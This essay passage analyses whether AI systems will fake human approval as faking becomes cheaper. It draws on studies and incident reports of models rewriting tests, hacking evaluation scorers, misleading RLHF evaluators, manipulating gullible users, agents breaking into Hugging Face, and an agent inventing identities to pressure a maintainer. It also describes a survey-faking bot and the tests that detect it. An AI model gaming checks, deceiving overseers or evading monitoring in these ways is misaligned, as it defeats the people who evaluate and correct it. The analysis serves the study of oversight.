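Dependence on humans also weakens outside AI systems, in governments and economies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people for two reasons: people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police and the army. The second reason gets less attention because it has always been present. Even a totalitarian state needs people to carry out its orders, and those people can refuse.

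The nearest historical comparison is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes on its citizens. Such states tend to be less accountable to the public, and they can keep the loyalty of the elite and the army by handing out money. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to go further, because it could replace citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The comparison doesn't make this inevitable, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But Norway was already a democracy, and it still needed its citizens' work and taxes.

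A generous state could pay everyone an income out of AI profits. That would keep people fed, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people might be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what the economy produces.

None of this requires an AI to deceive anyone. In the earlier example of a city that lets an AI assign places in public housing, the system at first depends on officials to carry out its decisions. Later the city connects it to electronic locks and automatic payments for speed, and the system no longer needs the officials' cooperation. Substitution has made their consent unnecessary without the system faking it or taking anything by force, so checks for cheating would find nothing.

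*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how such steps reinforce one another. Human deliberation looks slow, so institutions delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the results, so further delegation looks even more sensible. They keep their votes and formal authority but no longer make the real decisions.

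Delegation needn't go that far. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people don't have to supervise every action or understand every part of a system. They need working institutions through which they can set important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements. The danger is losing those institutions permanently. A city could delegate a great deal and keep control if it could still disconnect the locks and put its officials back in charge, and if someone still knew how to run the housing office.

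### How long the need might last

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes that dependence ends when a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without any humans. Cotra considers this plausible within five to ten years and, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, puts it at more likely than not within ten. These are one forecaster's judgements about a civilisation that would have to mine its own ores and make its own chips, so they are very uncertain.

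Exchange could weaken well before AI becomes fully self-sufficient. Lo and Zhao's limit of 13 percent concerns recovery from failures, which is a much narrower ability. Cotra also expects less demanding milestones to matter more for policy, such as those based on how many people a given population of AI systems needs and whether those people need expertise or could follow the AI's directions.

The second point affects their bargaining power. A technician can demand a lot if nobody else can repair a chip factory, but very little if the job is to tighten whichever bolt the AI points to, because almost anyone else could do it. And if an AI needs 100,000 skilled technicians, they might bargain mainly for themselves, much as the army does in a rentier state.

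## Do more capable systems fake approval more often?

As long as AI systems need people's approval, it matters whether faking it saves them effort. If the objection to exchange is right, this saving, E − F, will increasingly outweigh the deterrent, so more capable systems should fake approval more often. Most of the evidence is about whether a system will fake when that is how to get a good score. Much less of it is about how much effort the honest and dishonest routes each take. Willingness to cheat doesn't show that cheating saves effort, since a system may be willing to cheat when it is very hard or unwilling to when it is easy.

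### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people would probably rate highly. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

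After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but the share that was correct barely rose. In one version of the reading task, evaluators approved 65 percent of wrong answers, up from 41 percent before training, so their chance of catching a wrong answer, q, fell from 0.59 to 0.35. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

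Training that rewarded answers for looking correct caused the difference. Greater capability doesn't explain it, because the trained and untrained versions were the same size and about equally good at the task.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another, users asked for support with a harmful habit, and only 2 percent were gullible enough to reward the chatbot for encouraging it. The chatbot learned to encourage the habit in those users and give everyone else proper advice.

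An average detection chance can therefore be misleading. Suppose 98 percent of users would catch bad advice nine times out of ten, and the other 2 percent never would. The average is 88 percent, but a system that can tell the two groups apart can give the second group bad advice with no risk of detection. Williams and colleagues also tried to remove the behaviour. Filtering out problematic conversations helped in some settings but taught the chatbot subtler manipulation in others. Ordinary safety training improved its scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

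The users in that experiment were language models, and the researchers designed some of them to be gullible. The result shows what a chatbot can learn from training if such users exist, but not how common such users are.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competition for an audience. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. The results below are for the training method that also used the audience's comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

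| Task and model | Gain with the audience (points) | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou found that harm rose in nine out of ten cases, including those with other kinds of harmful content and a second training method. They describe this pattern as trading alignment for success. But some of the pairings in their summary are misleading. For example, they pair a 6.3 percent rise in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

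The table also suggests that lying wasn't the main way the models won. Only 2.6 percent of Llama's trained sales pitches misrepresented the product. Even if every one of those had beaten its rival, they would account for at most 1.3 points (0.026 × 50) of the 5.9-point gain. The rest came from pitches that an AI checker found accurate. Real people also chose the trained model's descriptions in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. An accurate pitch can still manipulate, but these figures don't show that deception was the easier way to win.

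### Tasks with no honest solution

Another way to study willingness is to make honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in standard programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were flawed. Any model that passed had cheated, for example by rewriting the tests or by recognising a test and returning the expected output.

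GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, passed 76 percent of the tasks from real software projects when one test expected a wrong value, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted one another. It could pass these altered tasks only by cheating. Models that did better on the original tasks generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. However, this measure counts only successful cheating, so a weaker model that tried to cheat and failed would look honest. Part of the trend may therefore reflect greater skill at cheating rather than greater willingness to cheat.

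The cost comparison looks different when there is no honest way to pass. Let V be what a pass is worth to the system. If it behaves honestly it fails and gets nothing. If it fakes and someone catches it, it also fails, so it has nothing extra to lose. Faking is then worthwhile whenever

F < (1 − q) × V.

Suppose a system can't pass a task honestly, a pass is worth 100 points, and faking one takes 10 points of effort. Faking is then the better choice until the chance of detection reaches 90 percent. A high cheating rate on such tasks shows that a system will fake a pass when it would otherwise certainly fail, but not what it would do if it could pass honestly with 20 points of effort or fake a pass with 5.

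Zhong and colleagues also let a model stop and flag the task for a human if it noticed a flaw. This option reduced the rate of cheating on the contradictory tests from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, another OpenAI model. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

In the formula, if stopping honestly is worth X to the system, faking is worthwhile only when (1 − q) × V − F is greater than X. With a 50 percent chance of detection and the same figures as before, an honest exit worth more than 40 is enough to prevent cheating. On a set of short programming puzzles, stricter wording of the instructions also reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent. Neither the exit nor the wording made cheating harder, so both must have worked by making the model less willing to cheat.

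A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

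This cheating took a lot of work. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. They had found a way to produce the required answers within hours, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them, so they put more work into faking instead of giving up. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task. The incident is strong evidence that agents are willing to fake results, but it doesn't suggest that faking now takes little work.

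### Difficulty or capability

An impossible task is the extreme case of a hard one, so cheating may depend on how hard a task is for a particular model. Suppose each honest attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, and the model can keep trying. It needs 1/p attempts on average, so the cost of earning a pass is

E = C/p.

The strong system in the first invented example could do honest work for 20 or fake it for 5, and it lost 200 if caught. If its honest attempts sometimes fail, the comparison changes as follows:

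| Chance that an honest attempt succeeds (p) | Cost of earning (E) | Saving from faking (E − F) | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 35 | 0.175 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 95 | 0.475 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 195 | 0.975 |

On any given task, greater capability therefore reduces the incentive to cheat. If the old model succeeded a fifth of the time and the new one always succeeds, faking saved the old model 95 but saves the new one only 15. The incentive rises again when people give the new model tasks as hard for it as the old tasks were for the old model.

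Evidence from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits this account. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how it scores cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11 hours |
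| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's ability. But Sol cheated often on the tasks it was least certain to complete honestly. If it had cheated mainly on short tasks that it could do anyway, the scoring rule would have made much less difference. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for the estimate.

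The gap was smaller for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, whose horizon was 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed. Those figures come from a weak source, an AI-generated news report by Smith, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*.

METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. Yet it doubted that Sol was far more capable than the best models at the time, so capability alone seems unlikely to explain why Sol cheated more. Differences in training are a plausible cause, though METR notes that instructions and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

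Models other than Sol also cheat on long tasks. METR examined models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to URIBurner's summary of that work, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more involved cheating. Redwood Research observes that current models seem most likely to misbehave on ambitious or impossible tasks, perhaps because they can't succeed honestly. In ImpossibleBench, letting models retry after failing raised their average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent.

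But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. When one test expected a wrong value, which made the task impossible, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the tasks from software projects but only 2.9 percent of the short puzzles. The projects were more complex and the models had more tools for them, so there may have been more ways to cheat. Long tasks also offer more ways to cheat. Length, complexity and the chance of honest success usually change together, and these studies don't separate their effects.

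If models do cheat more on harder tasks, giving stronger models harder assignments, such as the thirty-year repair plan, could make faking easier than doing the work again, in the cases where results are hardest to judge.

### Newer models that cheat less

Developers have reduced cheating between generations, at least on their own tests. According to an Anthropic report quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the expected test answers straight into their programs 67 and 69 percent less often, respectively, than Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model they replaced.

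Anthropic's tests of newer models on impossible coding problems give a less regular picture. The figures come from *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, and from an article on Claude Opus 4.7 by AllThings.How:

| Model (2026) | Cheating rate | Rate when told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
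| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Contrary to the objection, Mythos Preview, the most capable of the three, cheated least by default. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 cheated equally often by default, but the instruction reduced cheating much more in Opus 4.7. All the rates are multiples of 2.5 percent, so the test may have had as few as 40 runs, in which case the difference between 45 and 37.5 percent is only three runs. The improvement under instruction is larger and harder to dismiss as chance.

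Rates in ordinary use are far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes occasional attempts to get around safety filters and network restrictions, and rarer attempts to reach a service illegitimately. The model made these attempts to finish the user's task, and they occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses Anthropic monitored, about the same rate as for its Mythos 5 model. This rate isn't comparable with one measured on impossible problems, because most everyday requests give a model no reason to cheat.

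Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently although it was unsure. This is a milder way of faking approval, because a user who takes confidence as a sign of knowledge will rate the answer too highly, even though the exchange breaks no obvious rule.

OpenAI describes a larger change between Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In a test informed by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave both models difficult or impossible tasks. Sol, running without OpenAI's production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases, and Astra did so in none. This counts against the idea that greater capability must bring more cheating. But OpenAI designed the test itself, and the incident had given it strong reason to correct this particular behaviour. The result doesn't show that Astra avoids other kinds of cheating.

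A broader comparison points the same way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as many times as Sol. It also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor and less likely to contain incriminating information.

The second finding makes the first harder to interpret, because the rate of detected cheating is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection. In an invented example, both models cheat on 10 percent of tasks, but monitors catch 80 percent of Sol's cheating and only 40 percent of Astra's. The detected rate would then fall from 8 percent for Sol to 4 percent for Astra, even though both cheated equally often. OpenAI's other evaluations support a real improvement, but METR had warned in its report on Sol that far less visible misconduct in future models could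 mean that they had learned to evade detection.

### What it costs to persuade

Studies of persuasion come closer to measuring cost. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after a text conversation. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved participants 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

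Coaching the debaters against the AI reduced its lead but didn't eliminate it. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. If people could enforce a cap on speed and length, it would therefore remove much of the advantage.

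These results show that AI has made it easier to influence people, but influencing people isn't always faking their approval. The researchers assigned each persuader a position and measured how far participants moved towards it, not whether they ended up with a better policy or a better understanding of the issue. An AI that can write a detailed case for any policy in a second can explain a medical treatment just as quickly. The same ability could reduce E as well as F, and the persuasion results don't show which falls faster.

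### Pricing both routes

None of these studies gave models of several generations a choice between an honest route and a dishonest one with known computing needs and risks. Such an experiment would start with tasks that each model can sometimes complete honestly, and add a shortcut that reliably produces a convincing fake. The researchers would measure how much computing each route takes. They would also set a real chance of inspection and a real penalty, and tell the model about both.

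They could then make the honest route gradually more expensive until the model switched to the shortcut. With h as the model's own aversion to dishonesty, the switch should come when the saving reaches

E − F = q × L + h.

Two inspection rates are enough to estimate both unknown terms. Suppose a model switches to cheating at a saving of 30 when the chance of detection is 10 percent, and at 50 when it is 30 percent. Raising the chance of detection by 20 percentage points raises the switching point by 20, so L is 20/0.20 = 100, and h is 30 − 0.10 × 100 = 20. Researchers could then use the switching points to estimate the model's willingness to cheat, separately from the resources cheating takes, which they would find by measuring both routes.

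Repeating this with successive models would separate explanations that current cheating rates combine. The researchers would need one fixed set of tasks and another adjusted so that every model had the same chance of succeeding honestly. If newer models cheated less on the fixed set but just as much on the adjusted set, task difficulty would be the better explanation. If the saving on the adjusted set grew with each generation while the switching point stayed the same, the objection would be right that faking approval had become easier relative to earning it. A falling switching point would suggest that training had made the models more inclined to cheat or less deterred by the risk of getting caught.

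To study approval itself, the researchers would need human judges with limited time, as Wen and colleagues used, because flattery can't change the result of a programming test. They would also need to disguise the experiment, because a model that suspects a test may behave unusually well. METR found that Sol often reasoned about being in an evaluation.

The hardest part is giving the model an incentive to avoid the extra work of being honest, since it has an incentive to save computing time only if training has penalised long or slow answers. The researchers could give every model a fixed budget for a series of tasks, so that effort spent on one left less for the others. Even then, the estimates of L and h would be in units of that budget, and they could be compared across generations only if the budget influenced each model's choices in about the same way.

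## Can human data and legitimacy be counterfeited?

Data is the only good humans supply that has visible prices for both earning and faking it. Companies pay people to answer surveys and grade AI output, and researchers have measured what it costs to have a machine do the same. A system can avoid paying people through fraud, by passing off invented answers as a person's, or its developers can use substitution, by training it without human answers.

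### Survey answers at five cents each

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that takes online surveys while posing as a person. One part reads the survey page, and another passes each question to a language model, in this case OpenAI's o4-mini. For every survey, the program randomly draws a person's age, income, party, education level and home state, in proportions that match census estimates. It also stores its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. A prompt of about 500 words instructs the model to answer as that person would but gives no advice on particular questions.

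Survey researchers use attention checks, such as telling respondents to pick a certain option, to catch bots and careless people. Westwood gave the program 20 such checks 300 times each, and it passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8 percent). It also hid abilities that would have shown it was not human. When asked to do something few people can, such as quote the US Constitution exactly, it declined 97.7 percent of the time.

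Each survey costs the program about $0.05, and a typical survey pays a person $1.50. If a cheat who is caught loses only the payment, faking is profitable whenever (1 − q) × $1.50 is more than $0.05, where q is the share of fakes that checks catch. Checks would therefore have to catch about 97 percent of fakes to make faking unprofitable.

But the trials tested only the content of the answers. To save time, Westwood generated them without running the part of the program that imitates human typing and mouse movements. This matters because typing can expose an AI agent. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. The most effective checked for typing that was too fast or too regular,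 or that involved too few keystrokes. Others used transparent text, which people can't see, to tell any AI reading the page to give an unlikely answer.

Together, the five tests flagged 2.4 percent of the people and every commercial agent that worked from simple instructions. They also caught all six agents that independent experts had built to avoid detection without knowing the tests. One further agent got past four of the tests every time, because its designer knew every test and could practise on the survey. The designer didn't try to get past the fifth, reCAPTCHA. This agent cost $6.23 and took 22.5 minutes per survey, while a person received $1 and took 8.2 minutes. Faking a response therefore cost $5.23 more than paying a person, so no penalty would be needed to deter it.

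That protects surveys from people who fake answers for the pay, but not from someone who wants to change the result. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 biased responses would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Even at $6.23 each, 52 responses cost only $324. The manipulator would also have to get fake accounts into the polls' samples, which Westwood thinks is easiest where anyone can join and probably impossible where pollsters select people by postal address.

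### How much of it is happening

Zhang and colleagues ran their five tests on seven survey platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed were probably people who had looked up answers or pasted text.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, so the study's lead author suspects the flagged answers came from older scripted bots. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers test its detector.

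Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel, where the company tracks each account's device, history and behaviour across many surveys. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The argument from repeated dealing applies here on a small scale, because an account with a good record is worth protecting.

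An open survey has no such accounts. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one for which the researchers expected about 60 responses and had received 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. The volume made the fraud obvious. Thirty fake responses might have gone unnoticed and would still have made up almost half the data.

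Real people sometimes submit answers that aren't their own. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a Prolific pilot in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but an identity check wouldn't catch the others, because they are who they claim to be.

Fake answers that pass every check can still misrepresent what people think. Westwood repeated an experiment on whether Americans would support a military strike on another country. In an earlier version with human participants, 50 percent supported a strike when the target was not a democracy and 41 percent when it was, a gap of 9 points. In the answers from Westwood's program, support was 57 and 23 percent, a gap of 34 points. The program had guessed the researchers' hypothesis in more than 84 percent of trials,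 and its answers fitted that hypothesis too closely.

Like invented patient records, responses like these would only mislead an AI that relied on them. But an AI might be tempted to invent them if it had to give the data to someone else. For example, if a city required its housing system to survey tenants before changing the rules, the system could meet the requirement with responses from tenants it had made up.

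### Training without new human data

Developers can also have one model write training data for the next. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that repeating this makes models worse with each generation, and that models lose the rarer features of the original data first. Researchers call this model collapse.

Errors accumulate when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose each model estimates the average number of days tenants will wait for a repair before complaining. The first model learns from 1,000 tenants, and its estimate is slightly off by chance. The second learns only from 1,000 answers generated by the first, so it inherits that error and adds a new one. Each later model is trained the same way. The new errors are independent and about equally large, so the average squared error grows by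 the same amount each time. By the hundredth model, it is 100 times as large as it was for the first.

Keeping the old data changes this. The hundredth model then learns from 100 batches, and the newest batch makes up only a hundredth of the total. Its new error therefore counts for 1/100 as much, and the squared error for 1/10,000. Adding up the squared errors of all the generations gives

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

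which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table compares this with two ways of adding new human answers, again with the first model's average squared error set to 1:

| What each new model learns from | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's answers | 10 | 100 |
| 10% new human answers, 90% the previous model's | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| All earlier data plus the previous model's answers | 1.55 | 1.63 |
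| All earlier data plus new human answers | 0.10 | 0.01 |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that accumulating data in this way prevents collapse rather than just delaying it. *Position* (2025) points out that the share of real data can then fall towards zero without the error growing forever. In the third row, only 1 percent of the hundredth model's training data came from people.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It finds that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally works less well than training on the same amount of real data, unless the synthetic share is vanishingly small. The harm is greater for larger models when the synthetic data differs significantly from the real data. The last two rows of the table show how both conclusions can hold. Keeping the old answers stops the error from growing out of control, but another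 99 batches from real tenants would have made the estimate far more accurate.

A stable model can also fall out of date with the people it describes. If tenants become less patient after the first survey, the models in the first and third rows never reflect the change. In the second row, each generation closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, so after ten generations the estimate has covered about 65 percent of the change. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough ratio of real data is critical for keeping models stable, but exchange also needs that data to be recent.

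Automatically checked tasks replace even more human work. A model attempts a programming problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and training reinforces those that pass. If the model solves the problem one time in five, a reliable checker discards the four in five answers that are wrong, adding information that the answers alone lack. Somebody still has to write the problem and the tests, but developers can reuse them.

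This works well for programming and mathematics, where a program can recognise a correct answer, but no program can work out from first principles whether tenants would accept a new rule about repairs. Human data about skills is therefore easier to replace than data about people's wishes.

### What developers still buy

Substitutes for human data hadn't shrunk the market for it by 2026. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, had nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue from AI training, up from $550 million. Its competitor Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue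 to its contractors, which would be roughly $400 million for those six months.

Investors expect the demand to last. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that a funding round in November valued the company at $20 billion. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, whose company sells specialised knowledge, says demand for it grows as models become more capable. In July, Mercor had announced it was buying a company that designs simulated software environments where AI can practise tasks. Some researchers think such environments could partly replace human feedback, so Mercor may also be preparing for that possibility.

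These sums show that developers still need people, but mainly people with particular skills. Much of the money goes to lawyers, doctors and researchers who grade answers in their own fields. A doctor who corrects a diagnosis makes the model better at medicine, but the correction doesn't show whether patients want a machine to diagnose them. Developers could keep paying experts well for years while learning little about what everyone else wants.

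### Being entitled and being believed

"Legitimacy" can mean that an authority is entitled to make decisions for others or that people believe it is, and either can be true without the other. Suppose tenants vote every year on whether the AI should keep assigning public housing. If the AI tells them that waiting times have fallen when they have risen, it may win the vote, and officials and tenants will comply as before. But the tenants haven't given valid consent, any more than a patient has consented to an experimental operation after a surgeon described it as routine.

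Nobody can forge entitlement in this sense, because a better lie would make more people believe in the AI's authority without making their consent any more valid. Some philosophers base entitlement on good decisions instead of consent. On their view, a system that got the job by lying might still be entitled to keep it, but only if it actually made good decisions and didn't just claim to.

This rescues exchange only under certain conditions, because an AI that runs public housing can do its work as long as people comply, and people comply with an authority they believe in. Entitlement can affect the AI's choice in two ways:

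- The AI may want to be entitled for its own sake. Then no dishonest route leads to what it wants, and F, the cost of getting it dishonestly, is in effect infinite. But developers would first have to give the AI that desire, which is the task of alignment.
- Institutions may discover that the consent was invalid and take the authority away. The difference between real and apparent legitimacy then works through q and L, like any other check.

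For the second case, suppose that winning support honestly costs the housing system 100 in better service, faking it costs 5, and losing its authority (L) would cost 400. Honesty is then cheaper if the chance of discovery is above 95/400, or about 24 percent. But if the city discovers the lie and lets the result stand, L is zero and faking support is cheaper however likely discovery is.

### Comments from people who never wrote them

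Public comments are a good test, because officials use them to judge whether a decision has support. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking websites or charging companies more for faster speeds. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021).

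A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). The money went to firms that were supposed to recruit real supporters, partly by offering prizes. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that investigators found no evidence that the internet providers had direct knowledge of the fraud. If the providers didn't know, they had paid for real support that their contractors faked.

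Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes another 7.7 million fake comments, on the other side of the debate, to a single 19-year-old student. One person could therefore fake comments on this scale before modern language models existed. Language models can now word each comment differently, which makes the fakes harder to spot than a million copies of one letter.

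These figures give the price of fake support but not of real support, so they don't show how much faking it saved. The episode does show that discovery can matter little. Signs of fraud were visible in 2017, but the commission repealed the rules anyway, and the Attorney General's report came out more than three years later. The fakes may not have changed the outcome, since the commission's chairman already favoured repeal, but what happened would do little to discourage anyone from trying again.

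A more recent case shows how hard it can be to establish what happened. In June 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have phased out gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, which, Government Technology reports, advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns.

The agency became suspicious and contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine. Only five replied, and three of them said they hadn't sent a comment. Even if those five were typical, the true share of senders who hadn't commented could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The agency never established that AI had written the comments. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, according to Canary Media's *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*, though the company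 offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. State lawmakers asked for an investigation in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

People ran both campaigns, but in August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that an AI agent had tried something similar without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had internet access and some of the developers' safety filters were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several identities and using them to pressure the volunteer who decided what went in. The volunteer examined the code and rejected it.

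AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions, and it can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a simulation. It also says that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Still, inventing supporters didn't get the agent what it wanted, because the volunteer's decision depended on the code itself, and endorsements don't make harmful code safe.

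Officials can't always decide that way. If they need to know whether tenants accept a new rule, they have to check that the responses come from real tenants. The air regulator is considering a system to verify that commenters are human, and proof-of-personhood schemes aim to do this more generally. A regulator could also choose 500 households at random from a list of addresses and send someone to ask them. Twenty thousand invented emails would then not affect the count, and anyone who wanted a different result would have to persuade the households.

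## Do checks keep pace as faking gets cheaper?

If faking gets cheaper, honesty depends more on q, the chance that people catch a fake in time to matter. Banknotes show what can happen to q when copying suddenly becomes easy. Excluding forgeries from Colombia, digital equipment such as scanners and colour printers produced about 14 percent of the fake $20 notes found in circulation in the United States in 1995, and more than 98 percent by 2004. Yet *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) reports that only about one in 10,000 US dollar notes was counterfeit.

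### Why cheaper fakes bring more checking

In Quercioli and Smith's model, forgers decide how good to make their notes, and everyone else decides how closely to examine each note before accepting it. Examining a note takes effort, but anyone who accepts a fake loses its face value if the next person spots it. People therefore examine a $100 note more closely than a $5 note, and examine every note more closely when more fakes are in circulation.

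Forgers keep entering the business until it stops being profitable. Suppose a forger tries to spend a hundred fake $20 notes and expects punishment to cost $900. If printing the notes costs $500, the forger breaks even when people catch 30 of them, since the other 70 bring in $1,400. If printing costs only $100, people have to catch 50 for the forger to break even. But people will check that carefully only if more fakes are in circulation. So cheaper forgery leads to both more checking and more forgery.

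Forgers can spend some of what they save on better fakes. In a version of the paper's worked example, the cost of forging rises with the square of a note's quality. If that cost falls by three quarters, forgers double the quality of their notes, people double their effort in checking them, and the share of notes that are fake doubles. People still catch the same proportion of fakes as before.

The model's general results are:

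| Change | Effort people put into checking | Quality of fakes | Proportion of fakes caught | Fakes as a share of all notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging gets cheaper | Rises | Rises | Can fall | Rises |
| Checking gets easier | Falls | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Penalties get harsher | Falls | Usually falls | Falls | Falls |
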